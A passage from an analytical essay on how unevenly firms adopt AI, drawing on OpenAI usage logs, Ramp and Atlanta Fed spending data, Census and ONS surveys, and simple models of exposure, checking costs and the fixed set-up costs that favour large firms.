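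Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The other 99 percent account for 20 percent, which implies a Gini coefficient for spending on these two companies of at least 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, and higher if spending is unequal within either group. The coefficient is based on total spending, so it reflects the size of firms as well as how heavily they use AI.

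### OpenAI's usage logs

The 8.3-fold gap in OpenAI's logs for June 2026, up from 2.6-fold in January, is also a percentile ratio. OpenAI compares the top 10 percent of its enterprise customers, ranked each month by output tokens per active user, with "typical" firms, which it defines as those between the 45th and 55th percentiles.

The last two columns of the example show why the wider gap does not prove that the same firms are pulling ahead. In one version of June, firm E extends its lead. In the other, E falls below the middle firm and B takes its place. The ratio and the Gini coefficient are the same in both versions because they don't depend on which firms use AI the most. OpenAI found that use became much more dispersed among its customers. The same firms staying at the top would produce that result, but so would a changing group of firms that each ran a big project for a month.

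To see whether the heaviest users stay ahead, researchers would have to take the top tenth of firms in January and check where they rank in June. Firms that reached the top in an unusually busy month would tend to fall back, so it would be better to rank firms on several months of earlier use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) follows fixed groups of OpenAI's enterprise customers but reports only each group's total use. Firms that had adopted by June 2025 generated about four times as many tokens by March 2026, while total use by all customers rose sevenfold. About half of the growth therefore came from existing customers, but the totals can't show whether the early leaders among them kept their lead.

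Firms in the top tenth also generate more tokens per user than typical firms within each industry. In June the ratio ranged from 5.3 in manufacturing to 11.7 in information and technology. Typical firms used similar amounts in every industry, so a manufacturer in its industry's top tenth generates roughly five times as many tokens per user as a typical technology firm. A company's industry is therefore a poor guide to whether it uses OpenAI's products heavily. Typical firms' use grew 1.9-fold to 2.8-fold over the past year.

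Agents, which write plans, code and commands as they work, account for much of the widening. According to Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT and similar tools without agents generated the overwhelming majority of enterprise output in the period they studied, which ended in March 2026. By June, OpenAI's agent Codex was generating 64 percent of the output that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

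The effect on an individual's token count can be large. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. The amount of legal work completed presumably grew by less than the token count.

A rough calculation shows how much this alone could raise the ratio. Suppose that switching to agents multiplies a person's tokens by 13, and that a third of users at top firms switch but only one in 20 at typical firms. Average tokens per user then rise fivefold at top firms and 1.6-fold at typical ones, which raises a ratio of 2.6 to about 8. Top firms in this example really have delegated far more work to agents, but 8.3 is a poor estimate of how much more work AI does for them.

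Measures that don't depend on the length of the output give smaller gaps. Each week, 21 percent of active users at OpenAI's top firms use plugins, which connect agents to company data and tools, compared with 9 percent at typical firms. For skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, the shares are 19 and 3 percent. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that firms at the 95th percentile sent about twice as many messages per seat as the median firm, and that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many as the median worker. These figures can't be combined with the 2.6 and 8.3 into a longer series, because the units and percentiles differ.

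In more recent data, too, total requests grew much more slowly than requests to advanced models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the average active business user sent 1.4 times as many requests in late November as in late April, but 3.5 times as many to OpenAI's most capable models. These averages don't show whether the gap between firms continued to widen after June.

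Heavy token use also does not mean that agents are working around the clock without people. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The evidence is only suggestive, because customers' emails and orders also arrive mostly on weekdays, so an agent that handled them on its own would also do less on Sundays.

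Measured intensity also depends on the denominator. OpenAI divides tokens by active users, while Ramp divides dollars by all employees. If ten engineers at a 100-person firm each generate 100,000 tokens, and 80 people at another firm of the same size each generate 20,000, the first firm is five times as intensive per active user, but the second generates more tokens per employee (16,000 against 10,000). Chatterji and colleagues use four measures of intensity and caution that no single one captures all of it.

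OpenAI's logs cover only what customers do on OpenAI's products. In October, 44.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Ramp finds that the heaviest spenders use several providers. A company that writes its software with Claude and its emails with ChatGPT would look like a light user in OpenAI's logs. The logs also exclude firms that use no AI.

OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one. It also has a commercial interest in the gap. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) urges leaders to "close the frontier gap" by using agents more widely, and offers enterprise customers a benchmark of their own use. Capelouto notes that the company was seeking corporate customers as it prepared to go public. There is no sign that the numbers are wrong, but OpenAI sells agents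 and benefits from a measure that rises steeply when customers adopt them.

### The Atlanta Fed's spending survey

The Atlanta Fed's executive panel provides a check on both companies' data, because its members respond regardless of which payment system or AI provider their firms use. In March 2026 the survey asked how much each firm had spent on AI in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026, including software, subscriptions, hardware, training and IT support. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports an employment-weighted average of $1,358 per employee for 2025 and $2,068 for 2026.

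These are annual amounts, whereas Ramp's are monthly. Ramp's October median of $16.32 comes to about $196 a year, close to the Atlanta Fed's median of at most $200. The match is partly luck, because Ramp leaves out firms that pay nothing, which raises its median, and spending on training and IT staff, which lowers it.

The figures for the top firms are harder to compare. The Atlanta Fed's top 10 percent starts at $2,800, which is at least 14 times the median. That ratio uses the 90th percentile, while Ramp's ratio of 49 for its top 10 percent uses the 95th. Some of the difference comes from the choice of percentile, and some from Ramp's many venture-backed technology customers. The Atlanta Fed survey's answers are also estimates, and those for 2026 are forecasts that executives made in March.

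In such a lopsided distribution, the average depends heavily on a few answers. Barrero and colleagues winsorize the data, replacing any value above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile. Without this step, the 2026 average would be $3,108 rather than $2,068. They use the lower average to estimate that American private firms spend $280 billion in total. The higher one would give about $420 billion.

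Planned AI spending grew in every industry, but the gap between industries also widened. Professional and business services firms expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, 74 percent more than the year before. Manufacturers expected to increase spending per employee by about a third, from $672 to nearly $900. Professional and business services firms therefore planned to spend nearly four times as much per employee as manufacturers in 2026, up from about three times the year before.

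## Differences between sectors

The share of businesses that use AI at all also varies widely across sectors. The figures below come from the Census Bureau's survey and date from different months, so each appears beside the national rate from about the same time.

| Sector | Businesses using AI | Date | All businesses | Ratio to all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 43.7% | July 2026 | 21.7% | 2.0 |
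| Professional services | 37.6% | July 2026 | 21.7% | 1.7 |
| Finance and insurance | 36.0% | July 2026 | 21.7% | 1.7 |
| Real estate | 29.0% | July 2026 | 21.7% | 1.3 |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3% | November 2026 | 25.0% | 1.0 |
| Retail | about 14% | May 2026 | 19.8% | 0.7 |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | late 2025 | 18% | 0.7 |

The July rates come from WeWork's *The New AI Divide* (2026), the office-rental company's analysis of Census data. The information sector covers software publishers, telecoms, data hosting and media. Bonney and colleagues place wholesale near the bottom with retail and manufacturing, and the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* also puts agriculture, transportation and construction there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 1.4 percent for construction and 18 percent for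 information, but those rates predate the broader question of November 2025, so they don't belong in the table.

Broad sector categories contain a lot of variation. AI adoption among computing and publishing firms is now above 60 percent, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis of the Census data reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Allen notes that pharmaceutical companies, probably heavy users, count as manufacturers.

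Health care seems to have overtaken the national rate of AI use when the survey question changed. Under the old wording, the sector's rate in 2025 was about 8.3 percent, according to TechTarget, when the national rate was around 9. In November 2025, the first survey with the new wording put health care at 18.1 percent and the country at 17.3. The old question asked about "producing goods or services", and a clinic that used AI for its paperwork may not have counted that. Health care stayed ahead through 2026, but Kent Applied calculates that its average lead shrank from 2.9 points in the first twelve weeks to 1.8 points between July and October. In the latest survey it was 0.3 points. Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

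AI adoption in the leading sectors has stayed at roughly the same multiple of the national rate. Professional services went from 1.8 times the national rate in late 2025 to 1.7 times in July 2026, while finance stayed at about 1.7 times. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the standard errors of sector rates at 1 to 3 percentage points, so changes this small mean little.

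Late in 2025, manufacturers and wholesalers expected their AI use rates to rise by 5 or 6 points in six months, compared with about 3 points in finance and professional services. The professional services rate would then have gone from 2.7 times the manufacturing rate to about twice. By May 2026, however, the Census Bureau described use as relatively steady in many sectors. Retailers expected their rate to rise only from 14 to 17 percent by the autumn. Such forecasts can be too low. In the latest Census data, the national rate was 2.3 points above what firms had predicted six months earlier.

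### What adopters use AI for

Even in the leading sectors, many firms do not report using AI. Bonney and colleagues found that between November 2025 and January 2026, 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance reported using it in some business function. The share has probably risen since. In WeWork's July figures, the rate was 77 percent for information firms with 250 or more employees. But the rate for finance firms of that size had fallen 10 points in six months, to 42 percent, while the rate for finance firms with 100 to 249 employees had risen 11 points, to 63 percent. I doubt that so many large banks and insurers gave up AI. More likely, few firms of each size answer, so the rates fluctuate.

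Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census Bureau's list. The most common are sales and marketing (52 percent of adopters), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Distribution, production and sourcing are the least common. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85 percent report that workers use it to write or edit, 50 percent to search for information or technical help, and 47 percent to analyze documents. Of these firms, 65 percent report three tasks or fewer.

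This pattern helps explain why physical sectors lag in adoption yet still use some AI. Nearly every company has to sell things and write emails, so a builder can use a chatbot for bids and brochures. But most of the work in manufacturing and wholesale is production, distribution and sourcing. Adoption rates in these sectors could therefore approach those of the leading sectors while firms still used AI for only a small part of their work.

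### How much of the gap lies between sectors

Knowing a firm's sector says surprisingly little about whether that particular firm uses AI. Suppose 23 percent of firms belong to a leading sector where 40 percent use AI, and the other 77 percent belong to a lagging sector where 14 percent do. These rates are close to those for information and retail in May. Overall adoption is

p = 0.23 × 0.40 + 0.77 × 0.14 ≈ 0.20

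Score each firm 1 if it uses AI and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of such a score is p(1 − p), and it splits exactly into two parts. With w as a sector's share of firms and pₛ as its adoption rate:

p(1 − p) = Σ w(pₛ − p)² + Σ w pₛ(1 − pₛ)

The first sum is the variance between sectors and the second is the variance within them.

- Between sectors: 0.23 × (0.40 − 0.20)² + 0.77 × (0.14 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.012
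- Within sectors: 0.23 × 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.77 × 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.148
- Total: 0.160

A firm's sector accounts for 0.012 / 0.160, or about 7.5 percent, of the variance in adoption. The other 92.5 percent lies between firms in the same sector. Finer categories explain little more. If computing and publishing firms made up 3 percent of all firms and had 60 percent adoption, and the rest of the leading sector had 37 percent, the share explained would rise only to 8.4 percent.

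Sector explains a low share of the variance partly because the outcome is yes or no. Sector averages can be 40 and 14 percent, but each firm is at either 0 or 100, so every firm differs from its sector's average. Sector would explain all the variance only if one sector were at 0 percent and the other at 100. Even two equally large sectors at 20 and 80 percent would explain only 36 percent of it. In our example, the best guess for a firm in either sector is "no", which is right for 80 percent of all firms.

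Sectors still matter, since the leading sector in the example contains 23 percent of the firms but 46 percent of the adopters. The 92.5 percent would not change if every retailer had the same 14 percent chance of using AI and adoption were a matter of luck, so it doesn't prove that firms in a sector differ in some deep way.

To show that the differences within sectors are real, we need a measure of how much firms use AI, such as OpenAI's usage logs. In those logs, firms differ far more within industries than between them. Chatterji and colleagues also find that firms with access to the same OpenAI product adopt it at different times, and that their workers differ in how heavily they use it.

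### Exposure, and how researchers score it

Sectors still differ on average, most obviously because they do different work. Economists define a job's or sector's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them.

The best-known exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 method as counting a task as exposed if a language model with GPT-4's abilities could at least double a worker's productivity at it. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, so a job with four exposed tasks out of ten scores 0.4. A sector's score can be the average of its workers' occupation scores. If 30 percent of workers hold jobs that score 0.4 and the rest hold jobs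 that score 0.1, the sector scores 0.19.

Other researchers start from the abilities that an occupation requires, or from the overlap between its tasks and the text of patents. All these scores are predictions. Eloundou and colleagues also published three versions of their scores that assume progressively more capable AI, which is sensible because a score based on GPT-4's abilities now describes an old model.

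Bick and colleagues compared predicted exposure to AI with workers' reported use of it. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which generative AI regularly helped with. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7 and 44 percent across tasks. The weaker predictors included a score from 2018 and the version that assumed the least capable AI.

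One explanation for uneven adoption is that a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain exceeds the cost to that worker. If a task's productivity gain is g, its adoption rate is F(g), the share of workers whose costs are below g. Some costs come from the task, such as a ban on putting confidential data into a chatbot. Others come from the worker, who may lack the skills or have never tried AI. Two tasks that are equally exposed to AI can therefore have very different adoption rates. For example, clerical workers use AI less than their jobs' high exposure scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills or face privacy and compliance rules. Workers in occupations with a lot of autonomy tend to use AI more than their exposure scores predict.

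Workers in every occupation still do some AI-exposed tasks without AI. The highest adoption rate for any task was only 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

### Checking and chains of tasks

Exposure scores tend to leave out the time it takes to check AI output. A programmer can run AI-written code and often find mistakes quickly by testing it, while someone who asks AI to assess a patient's condition may have to repeat the assessment to know whether it is right. Quick checking probably helps the information sector, where 34 percent of businesses whose employees use generative AI use it for coding, compared with 24 percent in professional services, according to the NC Department of Commerce.

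Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that the effort of checking AI's work depends on where a task sits in the workflow. They describe a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps in one go, the data scientist checks only the report. If a person did the analysis, the AI's data and the AI's report would each need a check. Adding a step to a chain of AI tasks requires no extra checking, though it gives the AI another chance to fail.

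In a simplified version of their model, a job includes three steps that AI could do, each of which takes a person 10 minutes. A person needs c minutes to check a result, whether it comes from one step or three, and the AI succeeds at each step with probability q. If an attempt fails, the AI starts again and the person checks again, so the expected human time for a chain of n steps is c / qⁿ.

| Minutes per check (c) | Success rate per step (q) | All by hand | AI, three steps in a row | AI, three scattered steps |
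|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 30 | 9 | 25 |
| 12 | 95% | 30 | 14 | 38 |
| 12 | 75% | 30 | 28 | 48 |
| 12 | 70% | 30 | 35 | 51 |

In the second row, AI saves 16 minutes if the steps follow one another and wastes 8 if other work separates them. The exposure score would be the same in both cases because the same three tasks are exposed. In the last two rows, raising the success rate from 70 to 75 percent changes the best choice from doing all three steps by hand to giving them all to the AI. Adoption in a sector where checking is slow could therefore seem stuck at a low level for years and then rise quickly after a modest improvement in the models. This is another reason to distrust adoption ceilings estimated from early data.

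Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research, slides and examples in one block before class, and can hand it all to AI and check it once. A tutor does the same kinds of work between asking the student questions and responding to the answers. I expect much of care work and shop work to look like tutoring, with short tasks exposed to AI scattered among tasks that only a person on the spot can do.

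A test of the theory combined the exposure scores with data on what people use Claude for. The tasks that AI did tended to come in consecutive runs. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, AI did fewer of the tasks in those where the exposed tasks were more scattered. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of task in occupations where it did the neighboring tasks.

These results fit the theory, but the data are rough. A GPT model supplied the order of tasks in each occupation, since O*NET doesn't record it. The data on Claude come from chats, and the users' occupations are usually unknown. Bick and colleagues found that classifiers assign too many such chats to generic tasks. They also found correlations below 0.4 among the chat-based measures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and between those measures and their own survey.

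### Physical work

Physical work is the simplest cause of low adoption. In the data of Bick and colleagues, no respondents used generative AI to drive trucks, collect specimens from patients or prepare treatment areas. These zeros are imprecise because some tasks had as few as 20 respondents, and a group that small would include no users about one time in eight even if the true rate were 10 percent. No respondents used generative AI to record service and repair work either, although that task is mostly writing, so low use in physical jobs does not come only from the physical tasks.

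These rates also exclude factory robots and other non-generative AI. Bick and colleagues regard the rates as lower bounds because workers may not notice AI built into other tools.

Of the businesses that don't plan to use AI in the next six months, 61.6 percent told the Census Bureau that it isn't applicable to their business, according to WeWork. But 22 percent said they had limited knowledge of what AI can do, which makes it hard to judge whether it applies to them. Some of the 61.6 percent will probably adopt AI later, so adoption could rise further than the figure suggests.

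### Data, regulation and old IT systems

AI needs data in a usable form, so sectors that had already moved their work to computers had a head start. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across sectors, the share of firms using AI correlates 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with the use of specialized software. These correlations are too high to separate the effect of AI from the effect of being digital in general. The paper also finds that AI adoption before 2022 correlates 0.89 with the Census Bureau's rates for 2025–26, so ChatGPT, which cost almost nothing to try, did little to change the order of the sectors. This is evidence against the hope that cheap chatbots would let lagging sectors skip the earlier stages of digitization, though the gaps between sectors may still have shrunk.

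Old IT systems are a related problem. In a survey of health care executives, 30 percent named integration with existing systems as a top obstacle and 30 percent named poor or fragmented data, according to PYMNTS's *60% of Healthcare Firms Use AI for Chatbots*. Hospitals often run clinical, financial and operational software that was not designed to work together. Doctors can still use a chatbot despite these problems, and 64.3 percent of AI-using firms in the Census data made no operational changes to use AI. Old systems are more of an obstacle when AI has to read patient records or place orders.

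In 2025, 15.1 percent of education businesses used AI, compared with 11.6 percent in finance, and the NC Department of Commerce also lists education among the leading sectors in the newer data. Lin classes education as AI-poor, which fits this evidence poorly. However, the Census Bureau's survey excludes government, including public schools, so Lin may still be right about those schools.

The effect of regulation is harder to assess. Among firms with no plans to use AI, 20.7 percent cited privacy and security, and Bick and colleagues think that responsibility for people's care or safety may hold back its use for some tasks. Yet finance, one of the most heavily regulated sectors, is among the leaders in AI use, and health care is slightly above average. I think regulation affects which tasks firms give to AI more than whether they use it at all.

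### Exposed sectors that don't adopt

The OECD compares the AI intensity of sectors on four measures: the share of online job advertisements that ask for AI skills, the share of patents that involve AI, exposure to AI (adjusted for barriers such as cost and regulation) and the share of firms that use AI. IT services, media and telecommunications rank high on all four. The measures diverge for other sectors, and the gap between exposure and adoption helps to distinguish sectors that are late to adopt AI from those with limited potential to use it.

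Computer and electronics manufacturing has high exposure to AI and many AI job openings and patents, but few of its firms had adopted AI at the time of the study. The OECD suspects that connecting AI to older factory automation is difficult. The sector seems to have started late, and there is some evidence that its largest companies have since adopted more AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scored large American companies from 1 (no mention of AI) to 5 (deep integration). In 2025, more than half of the companies in each of the semiconductor, technology hardware and software industries scored 4 or 5, while retailers and transport companies were adopting more slowly. The two studies cover different firms, and large companies may exaggerate their use of AI, so this is weak evidence that the sector as a whole has caught up.

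Construction ranks low on both AI adoption and exposure to AI. Software could help a builder plan shifts and order materials, but the OECD doubts that AI can do much for pouring concrete today. The sector's low adoption is better explained by how little of its work AI can do, at least until robots improve.

Digital experience doesn't fully explain the differences either. Makers of transport equipment use a lot of digital technology but have low exposure to AI and few AI patents, and wood and paper manufacturers are fairly digital but rank low on AI overall. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect correlation between AI and cloud computing, but perhaps only because the correlation compares broad sectors, such as manufacturing and finance, while the OECD looks at industries within manufacturing.

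## Why large firms adopt first

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, even within the same sector. The OECD's *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, which covers 15 member countries, found that sector mix does not explain the higher uptake in larger firms. The pattern predates ChatGPT. An American study by McElheran and colleagues, cited in *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026), found that fewer than 6 percent of firms used any AI-related technology in 2018, and that adoption was already associated with firm size, digital infrastructure and business strategy.

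### Rates by firm size

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveys businesses every two weeks and gives them a list of AI technologies to choose from. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a set of conference slides, breaks down the 2025 results by business size. AI was used by 24.3 percent of businesses with fewer than 10 employees, 27.2 percent of those with 10 to 49, 35.6 percent of those with 50 to 99, 38.2 percent of those with 100 to 249, and 44.4 percent of those with 250 or more. By June 2026, according to the ONS, 28 percent of the smallest businesses and 49 percent of the largest used AI. The survey leaves out finance, farming and government.

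A telephone survey for the UK government gave a lower rate, with 16 percent of businesses using AI in spring 2025. Larger and mid-sized firms led in adoption there too, according to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that worked on the survey.

Across the OECD, 20.2 percent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 14.2 percent in 2024 and 8.7 percent in 2023 (OECD, 2026). The rates by firm size come from ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, a briefing for a small-business forum in Paris.

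| | Small firms | Large firms | Gap in points | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023 | 7.0% | 30.4% | 23.4 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| OECD, 2025 | 17.5% | 52.1% | 34.6 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| UK, 2025 | 24.3% | 44.4% | 20.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| UK, June 2026 | 28% | 49% | 21 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The UK rows compare the smallest size band with the largest. ICSB notes that small firms in the OECD more than doubled their adoption rate in two years and still fell another 11 percentage points behind large firms. But at this stage of adoption, the percentage-point gap widens even if small firms are only adopting later.

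The odds of adoption, A/(1 − A), are a better test. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the odds equal e^(r(t − t0)). If two groups follow the same curve but one starts d years later, the ratio of the leader's odds to the laggard's stays constant at e^(rd). If the laggards had the same speed but a lower ceiling, this ratio would keep rising as the leaders' adoption grew. In these data, the ratio fell slightly across the OECD and hardly moved in Britain. Small firms in the OECD therefore look like late starters, roughly three and a half years behind large ones. With only two dates, though, a lower ceiling combined with faster growth would also fit.

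*AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports forecasts from the OECD's Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026. Small firms should narrow the gap with large firms in cloud computing by 2030, but the gap in AI will persist unless governments provide targeted support. By the end of the decade, large firms' adoption rate could still be nearly 80 percent higher than the average for all firms.

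This would narrow the relative gap, since the large-firm rate was 160 percent above the average in 2025. However, the large-firm rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the forecast also implies that at most about 56 percent of all firms will use AI in 2030. If adoption instead continued its 2023 to 2025 growth along logistic curves with a ceiling of 100 percent, about 74 percent of all firms and 91 percent of large ones would use AI by then. Recent data show some sign of the slowdown that the OECD expects. On a logistic curve, the odds of using AI would rise by the same factor each year, but the average firm's odds rose by a factor of 1.74 in 2024 and 1.53 in 2025.

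### Spreading a fixed cost

Large firms have more employees who might try AI, so they would report more use even if size didn't affect anyone's decisions. Suppose each worker in Britain had a 5.4 percent chance of using AI, independently of colleagues. A five-person firm would then have a 24 percent chance of having at least one user, about the actual rate for the smallest firms. A firm of 75 would have a 98 percent chance, but the actual rate for its size band was 35.6 percent. Respondents for larger firms evidently don't count every employee who opens a chatbot, and seem to report something closer to a decision by the firm.

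The usual explanation for why size affects that decision is a fixed cost, one that is the same however many people use the system. A firm with L workers adopts AI if

(g − p)L > F

Here g is the gain per worker, p is the price per worker, and F is the cost of setting AI up. F might include choosing a supplier, checking the legal position, connecting the AI to customer records and working out what to use it for. Subscriptions belong in p, and so does any training that every user needs. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest firm for which AI pays:

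L* = F / (g − p)

If AI costs $50,000 to set up and brings a net gain of $500 per worker, a firm needs 100 workers to break even. A firm with 40 workers would lose $30,000, while one with 1,000 would come out $450,000 ahead. Doubling the gain per worker or halving the set-up cost would lower the break-even size to 50 workers.

The threshold also depends on how long a firm can wait to recover its costs. In the example, it has one year. If the same set-up work lasts five years and the firm can count all five years of gains, the threshold drops to 20 workers, ignoring interest. A small firm that can't borrow may therefore reject a project that a firm of the same size with enough cash would accept.

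Real adoption rates rise gradually with size because firms differ in all three quantities. Suppose 60 percent of firms would gain a net $500 per worker, the other 40 percent have no use for AI at any price, and set-up costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The table gives the share of firms that adopt.

| Workers | Set-up cost up to $200,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
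| 20 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 100 | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| 400 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In this example, size affects only when a firm adopts. As set-up becomes cheaper, small firms catch up with large ones, and both groups level off at the same 60 percent. Small firms would have a lower ceiling if they also gained less per worker, for instance because they have less data or fewer repetitive tasks. They therefore catch up fully only if the set-up cost keeps falling and they gain as much per worker as large firms.

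New kinds of AI can raise the set-up cost again. An agent that places orders needs spending rules and access to a company's systems, while a chatbot needs only a login. Small firms could therefore fall behind in using agents even as they catch up in using chatbots.

### Why very small firms can break the pattern

A chatbot subscription has almost no set-up cost. When F is zero, L drops out of the formula and a firm adopts whenever g exceeds p, even if it has only one worker. A self-employed bookkeeper who values her time at $20 an hour breaks even on a $20 monthly subscription if it saves her one hour a month.

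Suppose a chatbot has no set-up cost and brings a net gain of $120 per worker, while a system built into the firm's software costs $50,000 to set up and brings $500 per worker. For a firm with L workers, the built-in system is better once 500L − 50,000 exceeds 120L, at about 132 workers. Smaller firms would buy the chatbot, larger firms would build the system, and a survey would count all of them as adopters. Firm size would affect which kind of AI firms use, but not whether they use it.

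The evidence fits this only partly. In the American data, adoption rates barely differ among firms with fewer than 50 employees, but in Britain the smallest firms still adopt least. The smallest British firms do seem to use AI heavily when they adopt it. In June 2026, 17 percent of British adopters with fewer than 10 employees told the ONS that they used AI extensively, compared with 9 percent of adopters with 250 or more. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates gives extensive use by about 4.8 percent of all the smallest businesses and 4.4 percent of all the largest, so the size gradient disappears by this measure.

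A tiny firm can reach extensive use more easily because one enthusiast may be half its workforce. Large businesses were also much more likely to say they didn't know how extensively they used AI, and the ONS had only just introduced the question. Still, the result is consistent with Ramp's payment records, in which small businesses that pay for AI spend more per employee than large ones.

Not all small adopters are technology startups. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) includes telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses, conducted between January and April 2026, and seven case studies of adopters. All seven are small or mid-sized organizations, including a coach company, a fashion retailer and an outdoor play charity.

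Younger firms in the euro area lead in AI adoption alongside larger ones, especially firms founded around or after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). New firms have no old software to connect and no established routines to change, so their set-up costs are probably low. Some may also stay small because of AI. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning showing that startups organized around AI have fewer employees and flatter hierarchies than comparable firms.

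### Public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise

Chatterji and colleagues, whose study drew on OpenAI's records through March 2026, also looked at which companies adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot that companies administer centrally. They matched its customers to the financial accounts of American public companies, then compared the 417 adopters they found with 11,784 companies that were not customers.

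| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Total assets | $4,394 million | $668 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| R&D spending | $113 million | $10 million |

Adopters' median revenue was nearly 11 times that of non-adopters. Larger companies were also more likely to adopt than others in the same broad industry and year, so differences between industries don't explain the gap. Within these groups, companies in the top 5 percent by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt, and those in the top quarter were 7.2 points more likely. Only about 3 percent of the companies in the data were adopters, so the largest companies adopted several times as often as the rest.

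Companies with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to adopt, but the difference was small. Companies with 2.7 times as much revenue per employee (one unit on a natural log scale) had adoption rates 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher, depending on what else the researchers held constant. Companies with more buildings and machinery per employee generally adopted less than otherwise similar ones.

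Chatterji and colleagues then asked whether adopters had built up more intangible capital, meaning assets such as know-how, software and good routines that a visitor to the company couldn't see. They estimated three stocks per employee as of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. One was software, which companies report directly on their balance sheets. The others were R&D and "selling, general and administrative" spending, a broad accounting category that includes management, marketing and training. For these two they added up past spending and let it wear out over time:

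Stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + spending this year

The depreciation rate δ was 15 percent a year for R&D and 20 percent for administrative spending. A company that spends $10,000 per employee on administration every year ends up with a stock of $50,000 per employee, the level at which 20 percent depreciation equals the new spending.

All three stocks predicted adoption. The table converts the coefficients into the extra probability of adoption that goes with doubling a stock.

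| Stock per employee in 2021 | All sectors | Without technology and high-R&D sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative spending | +1.4 points | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Software | +0.6 points | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| R&D | +0.3 points | +0.2 points |

The researchers measured these stocks of intangible capital before ChatGPT existed, so adopting it can't have caused them. But the results for administrative spending and software are no longer statistically significant when the sample excludes the technology and high-R&D sectors, which include much of manufacturing. This is partly because the samples shrink by about half, though the coefficient on administrative spending also halves. Company size predicted adoption about as strongly with each stock in the equation as without it, so intangible capital does not account for the link between size and adoption.

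Among adopters, though, usage per employee fell with company size. A company with twice as many employees generated about 37 percent fewer output tokens per employee, and so only about 26 percent more tokens in total. Larger companies had a smaller share of employees using ChatGPT Enterprise in a given week, but their active users sent about as many messages each as those at small companies.

The fixed-cost model can produce this result. If set-up costs $50,000, a company with 10,000 employees can cover it when only 100 of them gain $500 each, so adopting for a single department can be worthwhile. A company with 100 employees would need all of them to gain that much. Large companies may also employ more people in shops, warehouses or factories who have little use for a chatbot.

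The study covers one product from one vendor, so a "non-adopter" may use Claude, Microsoft's tools or employees' personal accounts. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that if large companies are also more likely to use rival products, this hidden use would make the gap between adopters and non-adopters look smaller than it is. They also dropped companies that bought other OpenAI products, such as ChatGPT Business, but not Enterprise. If those companies tend to be small, leaving them out could make the size gradient look steeper than it is.

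The researchers also kept only a random sample of the adopters they had matched, to protect commercial secrets, and didn't say how large a share it was. The true differences in percentage points are therefore probably bigger than the published ones. Public companies are large by the standards of the whole economy, so the study doesn't show how adoption varies among small private firms. OpenAI sells the product, and all five authors worked for it, three as employees and two as paid contractors. However, low use per employee at the largest customers is not an obvious selling point.

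### Complementary investment and the J-curve

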